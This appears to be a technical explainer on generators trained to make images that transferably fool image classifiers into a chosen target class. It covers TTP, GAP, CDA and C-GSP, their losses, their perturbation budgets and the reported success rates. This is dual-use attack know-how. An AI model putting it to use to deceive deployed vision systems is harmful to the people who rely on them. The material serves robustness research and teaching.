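# Perturbation generators trained to match the features of one target class

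## Adversarial examples, targeted transfer and perturbation generators

An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration, called a perturbation, that makes an image classifier give it the wrong label. The perturbation is usually too slight for a person to notice. Many methods compute a new perturbation for each image. A perturbation generator is a neural network that an attacker trains once and can then use to perturb any photograph in a single pass. The attacker can also choose the wrong label in advance. For example, a generator for "fire truck" perturbs photographs of geese or parachutes so that classifiers label them as fire trucks. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained such generators to make the features that a known classifier computes for perturbed images resemble those it computes for real images of the chosen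 class. Their method, called TTP, often works on classifiers that were not used in training.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to a classifier, including its weights, and can compute how its output changes with every pixel and use this to adjust the image. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited access or none. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review and benchmark more than a hundred attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They distinguish black-box attackers who query the model for its scores, those who query it only for its labels, and those who never query it and rely on transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a known classifier with frozen weights, and tries it on the victim model, which the attacker has not seen.

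The budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 16, the most common setting, a pixel with the value 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116. Researchers call this an L∞ constraint because it limits the largest single change but not the number of pixels changed. An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model classifies the image as any class but the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model classifies the image as the class the attacker chose. The target success rate is the share of perturbed images from other classes that the model classifies as the chosen class.

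### Comparing a classifier's outputs

Logits are a classifier's raw scores, one per class. Suppose a classifier has three classes, fire truck, goose and cannon, and gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit zᵢ and dividing each result by their sum: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

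Cross-entropy measures how far such probabilities are from a desired answer. If the desired answer is a single class t, the formula reduces to −ln pₜ. For "fire truck" that gives −ln 0.67, or about 0.40, and for "cannon" about 2.4. Only the target's probability enters the formula, so when the target is "fire truck", the split of the remaining 0.33 between goose and cannon doesn't affect the result. A targeted attack usually lowers the cross-entropy for the target class.

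The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), compares two whole distributions P and Q class by class. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If P is the output above and Q is the same classifier's output for a real photograph of a fire truck, say 0.67, 0.32 and 0.01, both have a cross-entropy of 0.40 for "fire truck". But D(P‖Q) = 0.24 ln(0.24/0.32) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.01), which is about 0.13, mostly because P's probability for "cannon" is nine times Q's. The order matters, since D(Q‖P) is only 0.07. TTP's main loss is the sum of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P).

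### Why targeted transfer is hard

The basic iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the target-class cross-entropy with respect to one image's pixels, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. Naseer and colleagues ran PGD at ε = 16 on a ResNet50 surrogate, a widely used convolutional classifier. For each of ten target classes, they perturbed 49,950 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of images in 1,000 classes. PGD produced the target class for 93.74% of the images on ResNet50, but for only 1.38% on DenseNet121, a convolutional network of a different design, and for less than 2% on each of the three other victims. Random guessing would produce it for 0.1%.

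Pushing an image out of its class is much easier than pushing it into a chosen one, since 999 of the 1,000 labels count as success. Two tests used the same surrogate architecture, perturbation budget and set of 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues ran 10 steps of an untargeted attack with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the earlier gradients. MobileNet-v2 then mislabelled 53.4% of the images and Inception-v3 37.4%. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S⁴ST*, ran a similar attack with a target for 900 steps, and it reached the target on 2.0% and 0.6% of the images. One team had described the same pattern in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest. Its targeted attacks from single models lowered other models' accuracy but almost never produced the target label.

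More steps alone do not help, but Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers had underrated per-image attacks because most stopped after 20 steps or fewer and so compared attacks that had not converged. Their own version used momentum and smoothed gradients, resized and padded the image at random during the attack, and ran for 300 steps. It also replaced cross-entropy with the negative of the target logit, −zₜ, so that the gradient with respect to that logit would always be −1. With cross-entropy, that gradient is pₜ − 1, which is −0.33 in the example above but only −0.01 when the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99%, so the attack stalls just when it has succeeded on the surrogate.

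From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the logit version's success rate rose from 29.3% at 20 steps to 72.5% at 300, while the cross-entropy version's rose from 26.9% to 42.6%. The random resizing seems indispensable. When Liu and colleagues added only this to their 900-step attack, the average success rate over 14 victim models rose from 0.8% to 22.4%. So the figure of 1.38% is fair for plain PGD but understates what an attacker can achieve by optimising one image at a time. The choice of target also matters. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on 89.9% of images when the target was already the second most likely label, and on 25.1% when it was the least likely.

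### Two earlier generators, GAP and CDA

With a generator, the attacker optimises the weights of a network rather than each image. During training, the attacker passes many images through the generator, feeds the perturbed images to the frozen surrogate, computes a loss, and uses its gradient to update the generator. Once the generator is trained, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach that later papers call GAP. It multiplies the generator's output, a perturbation, by min(1, ε/m), where m is the largest change in that perturbation. With ε = 10, a perturbation that peaks at 40 shrinks to a quarter of its size throughout. The method then adds the scaled perturbation to the image and clips the sum to the valid pixel range.

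For a targeted attack, GAP minimises the logarithm of the cross-entropy, ln(−ln pₜ). The extra logarithm makes the gradient with respect to the target logit (pₜ − 1)/(−ln pₜ), which approaches −1 as pₜ approaches 1. GAP's loss therefore avoids most of the stalling that Zhao and colleagues later described for per-image attacks.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators on a fixed random input instead of a photograph, which yields one pattern for all images. They tested both this single pattern and perturbations that varied with the image on Inception-v3, with a budget of 10 and ten randomly chosen target classes. On average, the single pattern reached its target on 52.0% of images and the varying perturbations on 89.1%. These are white-box results, because the generators were also trained against Inception-v3. The transfer tests in the paper are all untargeted.

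Naseer and several of the later TTP authors presented the second generator, CDA, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Its network outputs a whole image, and the attacker clips each pixel to within ε of the original, which changes only the pixels outside that range. The paper calls the classifier that supplies the loss a "discriminator". The term comes from generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, but CDA's classifier is a surrogate that stays frozen during the attack.

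CDA's main novelty is a relativistic cross-entropy, which takes the softmax of the difference between the perturbed image's logits and the clean image's logits. In an untargeted attack, for example, an image might have clean logits of 5, 1 and 0, the first for the true class, which the generator has so far moved to 4, 2 and 1. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the true class a probability of 0.84, so the gradient on that logit has a size of only 0.16. The relativistic loss uses the differences, −1, 1 and 1, which give the true class a softmax value of 0.06 and the gradient a size of 0.94. The generator thus gets a strong training signal while the surrogate still labels the image correctly. In a test with paintings as training images and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss raised the share of changed labels on DenseNet121 from 66.45% to 75.21%.

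It is less clear whether the targeted version of CDA has this advantage. The targeted loss printed in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* adds the cross-entropy of the perturbed image for the target class to the cross-entropy of the clean image for its true class. The generator affects neither the clean image nor the frozen surrogate, so the second term contributes nothing to its gradient, and the generator is effectively trained with ordinary cross-entropy. However, Naseer and colleagues described CDA as relativistic in 2021, and their targeted runs may have used a different formula.

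GAP and CDA performed similarly in that 2021 comparison. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, GAP reached 71.72% and CDA 73.57%, compared with 1.38% for PGD. Both generators reached about 16% from a VGG19 surrogate, an older design without skip connections. CDA had a clearer lead from DenseNet121 to ResNet50, at 54.28% to GAP's 47.85%. A large part of the improvement over PGD therefore came from training a generator on many images, before TTP changed what the generator had to match.

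### What a trained generator costs

Three attack designs can be reused across images. A universal pattern is a single perturbation added to every image. A single-target generator, such as TTP's, computes a different perturbation for each image, but always for the same target class. A class-conditional generator also takes the target class as input, so one network can serve many targets. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) names C-GSP and LFAA as examples of the conditional design, and presents them as a partial solution to TTP's need for a separate generator for each pair of surrogate model and target class.

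Per-image optimisation needs no training images and works for any image and any label, but the attacker must repeat it for every image. Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per image, and Liu and colleagues needed 1.45 seconds on a newer graphics card. GAP's generator took 0.28 milliseconds, but a generator must first be trained. Liu and colleagues report that training one generator for M3D, a later single-target method, takes about 10 hours and 50,000 images. Ten hours is enough time to optimise roughly 25,000 images at 1.45 seconds each, if the two timings come from comparable hardware. A generator therefore saves time for an attacker who wants a long stream of images classified as one target class. It is poorly suited to an attacker who wants a different target for each image, since training a generator for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than a year on one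 machine.

Speed alone does not decide between the two approaches, because which one is stronger depends on the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues found that their logit attack and TTP performed similarly at ε = 16, and that the logit attack matched or beat TTP at ε = 8. They suggested that TTP relies on visible patterns of the target class, which are hard to produce within a small budget.

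According to *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), the main limits of such generators include the need for large amounts of data from the victim model's own domain and the need to retrain for each label. Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that a generator trained on the victim models' own training images breaks the rules of a strict black-box test. This objection carries some weight against the usual ImageNet experiments, but less against generators trained on paintings.

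The burden of training a generator for each target class has also limited how many targets some studies test. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) uses ten generators released by the TTP team, because training one for every label in its test set was considered prohibitive. Liu and colleagues also used only ten target classes: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign.

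## How one generator serves one target class, and what it adds to an image

TTP uses the same network design as GAP and CDA, but the attacker trains it differently. The generator is a ResNet-type convolutional network. Its early layers shrink the image to a grid of features, residual blocks transform these features, and the last layers enlarge the result to the original size. Each residual block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction. Like CDA's, the generator outputs a whole image, which a fixed formula then brings closer to the original. The target class affects the network's weights only through the images that the generator's outputs are trained to resemble.

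### The training loop

For each target class, Naseer and colleagues used 50,000 random source images and 1,300 target-class images, all from ImageNet's training set. Each training step starts with a random batch from each set. The attacker also makes a copy of the source batch with random changes, such as a rotation, a crop or a shift in colour. The generator perturbs both versions of the source batch, and the bounding formula keeps each output within ε of its input, so the output for a rotated goose image stays close to that rotated image.

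The perturbed images, the perturbed copies and the target-class images then pass through the frozen surrogate, for example ResNet50. Three losses, explained in later sections, compare the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed images with those for the target-class images. Training adjusts the generator to lower their sum.

Naseer and colleagues updated the generator's weights with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Training lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the source images, for a total of a million source images counting repeats. If the two batches are equally large, as the loss formulas imply, each target-class image comes up about 770 times, usually paired with a different source image each time. Learning to turn one particular photograph into another therefore does little to reduce the loss, and the generator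 has to learn changes that work for many pairs.

After training, the attacker perturbs an image by running it through the generator once and applying the bounding formula. Training may need fewer than 20 epochs. In a test on a VGG16 victim trained on artistically restyled photographs, a TTP generator trained for one epoch outperformed GAP and CDA generators trained for 20.

### Keeping the output within the budget

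The bounding formula is

x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(W∗G(x), x − ε))),

where x is the original image, G(x) is the generator's output and W∗ stands for a slight blur. Take a pixel with the value 120 and ε = 16, which allows values from 104 to 136. A blurred output of 200 is too high and becomes 136, one of 90 becomes 104, and one of 125 stays 125. The outer clip keeps the result on the 0 to 255 scale. For a pixel of 250, for instance, x + ε is 266, and the clip lowers this to 255.

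The formula is flat outside the permitted range. Outputs of 180 and 200 both give 136, so a small change to either doesn't affect the loss, and the pixel contributes nothing to the gradient. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) avoid this by having the generator output a number f for each pixel and adding ε·tanh(f) to the image. With ε = 16, an f of 1 adds 12.2 and an f of 2 adds 15.4. The change approaches 16 but never reaches it, so some gradient always remains. They attribute part of their method's advantage over CDA to this smoother limit.

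The blur W is a Gaussian filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3×3 square around it. It removes patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. With the common weights of 4/16 for the centre, 2/16 for each side neighbour and 1/16 for each corner, a checkerboard of 80s and 160s turns into a uniform 120. The generator therefore has to use somewhat larger shapes, and Naseer and colleagues found that the blur made TTP more effective.

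The blur cannot push a pixel beyond the budget, because the limits apply after blurring. Training with the blur also matters. When Yang and colleagues blurred the output of CDA generators only after training, the transfer success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 fell from 57.6% to 31.3%, because those generators had learned fine patterns that the blur damaged.

### One network for each class

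TTP needs a separate generator for each target class and surrogate, so the number of generators grows quickly. The main comparison in the TTP paper covers ten target classes and nine combinations of surrogate and source images, which requires 90 generators. For a test with 100 target classes, Naseer and colleagues trained generators against ResNet50 only.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes using a separate generator for each target class as having low parameter efficiency, and presents class-conditional generators as the response. In C-GSP, Yang and colleagues' method, a small network turns the target class into a vector, and the generator attaches this vector to the image features at every position. Each training image gets a randomly chosen target, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate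 and eight target classes, a single C-GSP network averaged 51.1% over six victim models, while eight TTP generators averaged 46.0%.

That result does not hold for every surrogate. Fang, Kong and colleagues also tested both methods with ResNet-152 as the surrogate in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. The eight TTP generators averaged about 60% and C-GSP about 40%, so sharing one network between classes can reduce transfer considerably.

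Success also declines as a shared network takes on more classes. Yang and colleagues covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes by training 20 networks for 50 classes each. They grouped dissimilar classes together because similar ones interfered with each other during training. These networks averaged 29.1% success over the six victim models. Fang and colleagues replaced the class label with a text description encoded by CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They report that five such networks, with 200 classes each, perform comparably to C-GSP's 20 networks.

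Fang and colleagues also offer a compromise, in which the attacker trains a shared network for 10 epochs and then fine-tunes a copy for 5 more epochs on each class of interest. Eight classes take 50 epochs in total, compared with 160 for TTP. The reduction in computation may be much smaller, or there may be none, because the epochs may differ in size. Each TTP epoch covers 50,000 images, whereas the full ImageNet training set, which Fang and colleagues name as their training data, has about 1.2 million.

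### What the perturbation contains

A generator with a single target could in principle learn patterns that work only on its surrogate. To see what TTP had learned, Naseer and colleagues looked at the generators' outputs before the bounding formula was applied. They trained one snowmobile generator against DenseNet121 and another against DenseNet169, a deeper network of the same family. The first generator's output emphasised the blades of a snowmobile, and the second's emphasised pine trees. Photographs of snowmobiles often have pines in the background, so a classifier can use the trees as evidence for the class. Naseer and colleagues concluded that related models rely on different cues, and that a generator trained against several of them learns more general patterns.

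The example is suggestive, but it depends on interpreting a few pictures, and a victim model never receives the unbounded output. A more direct test uses the bounded perturbation. The experimenter subtracts the original photograph from the perturbed one, stretches the difference to the full range of pixel values and gives it to a classifier as an image. Yang and colleagues map a change of −16 to black, no change to mid-grey and +16 to white, which raises the contrast about eightfold.

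Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) ran this test on TTP with ten classes in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, the paper that introduced M3D. For each target, they used 450 photographs from the other nine classes. The table compares target success rates for the perturbation alone and for the complete perturbed image.

| Surrogate | Victim | Perturbation alone | Complete image |
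|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 33.96% | 84.42% |
| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 25.02% | 79.04% |
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 19.44% | 61.75% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 16.20% | 69.60% |
| VGG19 | ResNet50 | 10.58% | 47.07% |
| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 9.36% | 48.29% |

All these rates are far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so the perturbations carry information about the target class that other models can detect. The rates are still far below those for complete images, probably in part because classifiers are not trained on high-contrast patterns without a photograph underneath. Even ResNet50 assigned only 40.69% of the perturbations made against it to the target class, compared with about 97% of complete images.

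DenseNet121's rate of 33.96% is high compared with that 40.69%, so DenseNet121 seems to recognise most of what ResNet50 recognises in these perturbations. For perturbations made against VGG19, VGG19 assigned 75.11% to the target class, but the other two models assigned only about 10%. TTP's generators trained against VGG19 had learned patterns that mainly VGG19 recognises as the target class, which fits their weaker transfer from that surrogate.

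Yang and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on C-GSP. They made 1,000 perturbations against Inception-v3, and other classifiers gave the target class a mean confidence of 0.46 (DenseNet-201), 0.44 (Inception-v4) and 0.35 (ResNet-152). For perturbations from a per-image attack with momentum, the mean confidence was below 0.01. A stronger baseline would make the comparison more informative, since that attack ran for only 10 steps and hardly transfers. The C-GSP result still matters for TTP. C-GSP trains with cross-entropy and uses no target-class images, so a generator can evidently learn class-like patterns from a surrogate's classifications alone.

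The source images seem to have less influence on these patterns. Yang and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet, on everyday scenes from MS-COCO and on comic-book pages, and obtained recognisable patterns of the target class each time. The choice of source images did affect transfer, with success rates on DenseNet-201 of 79.9% for ImageNet, 70.3% for MS-COCO and 60.4% for comics.

### Adversarial examples as features of the target class

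Naseer and colleagues explain their results with a hypothesis from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Under this hypothesis, an adversarial perturbation usually adds real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people overlook. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every image in the worst permitted way. Suppose the average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but under attack its average is −0.2 and it favours the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

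Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a random target class, perturbed the image until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the classifier must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

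A harder version used a fixed rule for the new labels, such as labeling every dog as a cat. The visible features of dogs were now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on them would fail on ordinary photographs, but accuracy on those photographs was still 43.7%.

The hypothesis would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained separately on similar data come to use many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that manipulates these features affects all of them. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred best to the architectures that learned most from these images.

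TTP only partly fits this account. In the perturbation-only test, other models classify the pattern as the target class, as the hypothesis predicts. But the features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind are incomprehensible to people, whereas people can recognise blades and pines. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible link by proposing that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A snowmobile's blade would be another such part.

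The hypothesis does not cover all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that another researcher designed not to transfer, and a new classifier cannot learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. These bugs are unlikely to explain targeted transfer, because a separately trained model would need the same blind spot and would have to err towards the same class. They could account for part of what a generator learns against a surrogate such as VGG19.

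*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different doubt, about whether non-robust features are useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This matters less for TTP, which only needs other classifiers to respond to the same patterns. The most direct check would be to relabel TTP's perturbed images with their target classes and train a new classifier on them. Naseer and colleagues cite the hypothesis but did not run that experiment.

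### Does the pattern adapt to the image?

Naseer and colleagues describe TTP's patterns as "not constant" and say the generator adds different patterns to different images to maximize transfer. Their evidence is example pictures for target classes such as lipstick, sea urchin and sewing machine. By contrast, Nakka and Alahi (2025) observe in *NAT* that generative attacks often produce the same pattern whatever the input.

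Nakka and Alahi base this on LTP and BIA, two untargeted attacks that train a generator to push a surrogate's intermediate features away from those of the clean image. With VGG16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10, both generators added nearly the same circular texture to very different photographs. For LTP, they also measured how far each of the 512 channels in the attacked layer moved. One channel changed strongly and a handful moderately, while about 424 hardly changed. The channels that changed most respond to similar circular textures, so the generator had in effect learned one disruptive pattern and applied it across images.

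Nakka and Alahi did not test TTP, whose task differs from LTP's. LTP's loss rewards any large movement away from the clean image's features, which a single texture can produce, whereas TTP's outputs have to resemble a particular class. TTP could still repeat a pattern across images, because the target class is the same for every photograph and one good snowmobile pattern might work on all of them.

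The bounding formula alone makes perturbations vary somewhat between photographs. Suppose a generator ignored its input and always produced a uniform grey of 130. A pixel of 120 would rise by 10, one of 60 would rise by 16 and one of 200 would fall by 16, so different photographs would receive different perturbations. Differences between bounded perturbations are therefore weak evidence that a generator adapts to its input. The outputs before bounding, which Naseer and colleagues also show, are more relevant.

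The perturbation-only test rules out the possibility that every generator adds a single perturbation of its own to all its photographs. If each did, a classifier would assign either all or none of a generator's perturbations to its target class, and the average over the ten classes would be a multiple of 10%. The actual averages, such as 33.96% and 25.02%, are not multiples of 10%, so the perturbations differ enough to change a classifier's answer, though they could still be variations on one pattern.

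The labels "instance-agnostic" and "universal" don't show whether a generator's pattern varies from one image to the next. *Dual-Flow* (2025) applies the first to generative attacks, and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) applies the second even to generators that take the photograph as input, because one trained generator works for any image. GAP's white-box results suggest that such variation can help. To check whether it helps TTP, an experimenter could add the perturbation made for one photograph to another and measure how much the success rate drops. Neither Naseer and colleagues nor Nakka and Alahi report such a test, so the claim that TTP tailors its patterns to achieve the greatest transfer still rests on example pictures.

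## The loss that matches perturbed images to the target class

TTP's main loss, the distribution loss, is the two-way KL divergence between the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images and its outputs for real images of the target class.

### The formula

A training step involves N perturbed images and N target-class images. The surrogate turns each image into a vector of n numbers. Let pᵢ be the softmax of this vector for the i-th perturbed image and qᵢ the softmax for the i-th target-class image, with pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ as their j-th entries. The first half of the loss is

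D(P′‖Q) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ),

where P′ stands for the perturbed images and Q for the target-class images. The inner sum is the ordinary KL divergence between one perturbed image and one target-class image, and the outer sum averages it over the N pairs. Exchanging p and q gives the second half, D(Q‖P′), and the full loss is

L = D(P′‖Q) + D(Q‖P′).

The shared index i pairs the first perturbed image with the first target-class image, the second with the second, and so on. Both batches are random, so each source image is paired with an arbitrary target-class image.

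For a single pair, the two directions add up to a simpler expression, Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), called the Jeffreys divergence. Each class contributes the difference between its two probabilities times the logarithm of their ratio. In the earlier fire truck example, the two probabilities differ by 0.08 for both goose (0.24 and 0.32) and cannon (0.09 and 0.01), but goose adds 0.02 to the loss and cannon adds 0.18.

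### What the features are

Naseer and colleagues call the surrogate's final outputs "features" and the space they lie in its "latent space", though both terms usually refer to layers inside a network. For a surrogate trained on ImageNet's labels, n is 1,000 and the features are the logits, so the softmax vectors are ordinary class probabilities. For a self-supervised surrogate, which learns from unlabelled images, n is the length of the output vector and the entries do not stand for classes. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* also treats the loss as a match between label distributions.

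Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, so raising all of them equally doesn't reduce the generator's loss. Two images can have the same logits but very different features in earlier layers. A perturbed image of a goose can therefore have a low loss even if its features don't resemble those of a fire truck at any intermediate layer.

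Other targeted attacks use intermediate layers. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier for each chosen class and layer to estimate the probability that an image belongs to the class, given that layer's features. Their attack, FDA, perturbs one image at a time to raise this probability. It transferred best from middle layers, which they attribute to the final layers being more specific to one model. With DenseNet121 as the source model, FDA's strongest variant reached 34% on both VGG19 and ResNet50, whereas TTP reached 61.75% and 69.60% using only the logits.

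That comparison shows that an attacker can get strong targeted transfer without matching any intermediate features. It does not show that logits are the better place to attack, because FDA optimises each image separately for ten steps, while TTP trains a generator on many images. Generators had a large advantage over short per-image attacks even with ordinary cross-entropy.

### What random pairing does to the loss

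Naseer and colleagues do not work out how random pairing affects their loss. The derivation below uses only the formula above and a known result about averages of probability vectors.

A perturbed image has softmax output p. Over many training steps, similar images are paired with many target-class images, each with its own output q. The generator gets no information about which target image comes next, so the relevant loss is the average over all possible target images.

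The second half of the loss, D(Q‖P′), is easier to average. For one pair it equals Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼ ln pⱼ. The generator does not affect the first sum, which contains only the target-class output. In the second sum, averaging replaces each qⱼ with its arithmetic mean aⱼ. The part of the average that depends on the generator is therefore −Σⱼ aⱼ ln pⱼ, the cross-entropy of p against the vector a, which is smallest when p = a.

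For one pair, the first half, D(P′‖Q), equals Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ ln qⱼ. Averaging this loss means averaging ln qⱼ, and the average of logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If gⱼ is the geometric mean of the target-class probabilities for class j, the average loss is Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/gⱼ). The numbers gⱼ usually add up to less than 1, so they must be divided by their sum to become probabilities. The result is the normalised geometric mean, ĝ, and the average loss is smallest when p = ĝ.

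Together, the two halves average to

D(a‖p) + D(p‖ĝ) + a constant.

*On the symmetrical Kullback-Leibler Jeffreys centroids* (Nielsen, 2013) gives this expression for the general problem of finding the centre of a set of probability vectors, and shows that exactly one p minimises it. That p is a compromise between the two means.

As an example, suppose the target class has only two photographs. The surrogate is confident about the first and less sure about the second.

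| Output | Fire truck | Goose | Cannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Second photograph | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Arithmetic mean, best for D(Q‖P′) | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Normalised geometric mean, best for D(P′‖Q) | 0.792 | 0.132 | 0.076 |
| Best for the sum of both | 0.771 | 0.153 | 0.076 |

The geometric means before normalisation are 0.735, 0.122 and 0.071, which add up to 0.928. The best output for the full loss is, to three decimals, the midpoint of the two means.

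The means are close in this example because the surrogate's outputs for the two photographs are fairly similar. They differ more when the surrogate gives a class almost no probability for one of the photographs. If it gives "cannon" a probability of 0.1 for one fire truck and 0.00001 for another, the arithmetic mean is about 0.05 but the geometric mean, before normalisation, is 0.001. Minimising D(Q‖P′) therefore gives some probability to every class that is plausible for some target-class images, while minimising D(P′‖Q) favours classes that are plausible for nearly all of them.

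Even the best output does not bring the loss to zero, so a distribution loss that levels off above zero does not mean that training has failed. This follows from a general identity in Nielsen (2025), *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications*. The average divergence from a set of points to a chosen point equals the spread of the set plus the divergence from its centre to the chosen point, and the generator can reduce only the second part. In the example, the lowest possible averages are 0.069 for D(Q‖P′), 0.075 for D(P′‖Q) and 0.147 for their sum. The last figure is slightly more than the sum of the two separate minima because no single output is best for both.

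By the same reasoning, all 1,300 target-class images influence the distribution loss, on average, only through the two mean vectors, a and ĝ, each with 1,000 entries. An attacker could compute both vectors once, before training, and would then not need the images for this part of the loss. Training would not be identical, because it would lose the noise that random partners add to each step, and that noise might help or hurt. But the generator would still move in the same direction on average.

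### Does the loss compare distributions?

Naseer and colleagues say that TTP matches the distribution of perturbed images to that of the target class. They call these distributions P′ and Q, and each describes which outputs are common and which are rare across a set of images. The formula compares individual softmax outputs, one pair at a time. Each output is also a probability distribution, over 1,000 classes, but comparing them in pairs does not measure the difference between P′ and Q.

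Reordering a batch can change the loss, even though the set of images stays the same. Suppose the two perturbed images have exactly the same outputs as the two photographs in the table. The loss is zero if each perturbed image is paired with the photograph it matches. Swapping the pairing raises the loss to 0.604, although the two sets of outputs are still identical. A measure of the difference between two distributions would be zero in both cases.

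Random pairing produces each order half of the time, so this perfect match has an average loss of 0.302. A generator that gives every perturbed image the same central output, (0.771, 0.153, 0.076), has an average loss of 0.147. The loss is therefore lower when all outputs are identical than when they vary as the target class does. This holds whenever the target-class outputs differ, because the average loss has a single minimum, which is the same for every source image.

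Real outputs will still vary because the generator has a limited budget, some photographs are harder to push towards "fire truck" than others, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The distribution loss tends to reduce this variation. TTP's neighbourhood-similarity loss, which compares images within a batch, could in principle restore some of it.

*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that does compare two distributions of features, but each distribution comes from a single image, so the attack does not match a whole class either. It passes one perturbed image and one target-class image through the surrogate and takes a feature vector for each position from an intermediate layer. It treats the vectors from each image as a sample and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two samples. This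 statistic tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, to compare vectors within each sample and between the samples. The order of the vectors has no effect, so a dog on the left of one image can match a dog on the right of the other.

Gao and colleagues tried three kernels. The Gaussian kernel is the strictest, because its discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The linear kernel compares only their means, and the best polynomial kernel, which was purely second-order, compares averages of products of features. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, with randomly chosen target classes, the attack succeeded on 1.68% of images with the Gaussian kernel, 3.10% with the linear one and 7.36% with the polynomial one. These results give no reason to think that an attack must match a full distribution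 to transfer well, but they are weak evidence because the success rates are low and the kernels also differ in how easy they are to optimise.

The collapse to a central output isn't necessarily a weakness for an attacker, because the attack succeeds if the victim model classifies the perturbed images as "fire truck", even if they are less varied than images of real fire trucks. But the collapse weakens Naseer and colleagues' claim that the generator models the global properties of the target distribution, which is part of their explanation for TTP's results. In the TTP code repository, they write of bringing "global statistics" closer together, which fits the formula better because the distribution loss amounts to matching two averages.

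### How close it is to cross-entropy with soft labels

A hard label gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0, while a soft label spreads the probability over several classes. As the derivation shows, the second half of TTP's loss, D(Q‖P′), is on average the same as cross-entropy with a soft label, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The soft label is a, the surrogate's mean output for the target class.

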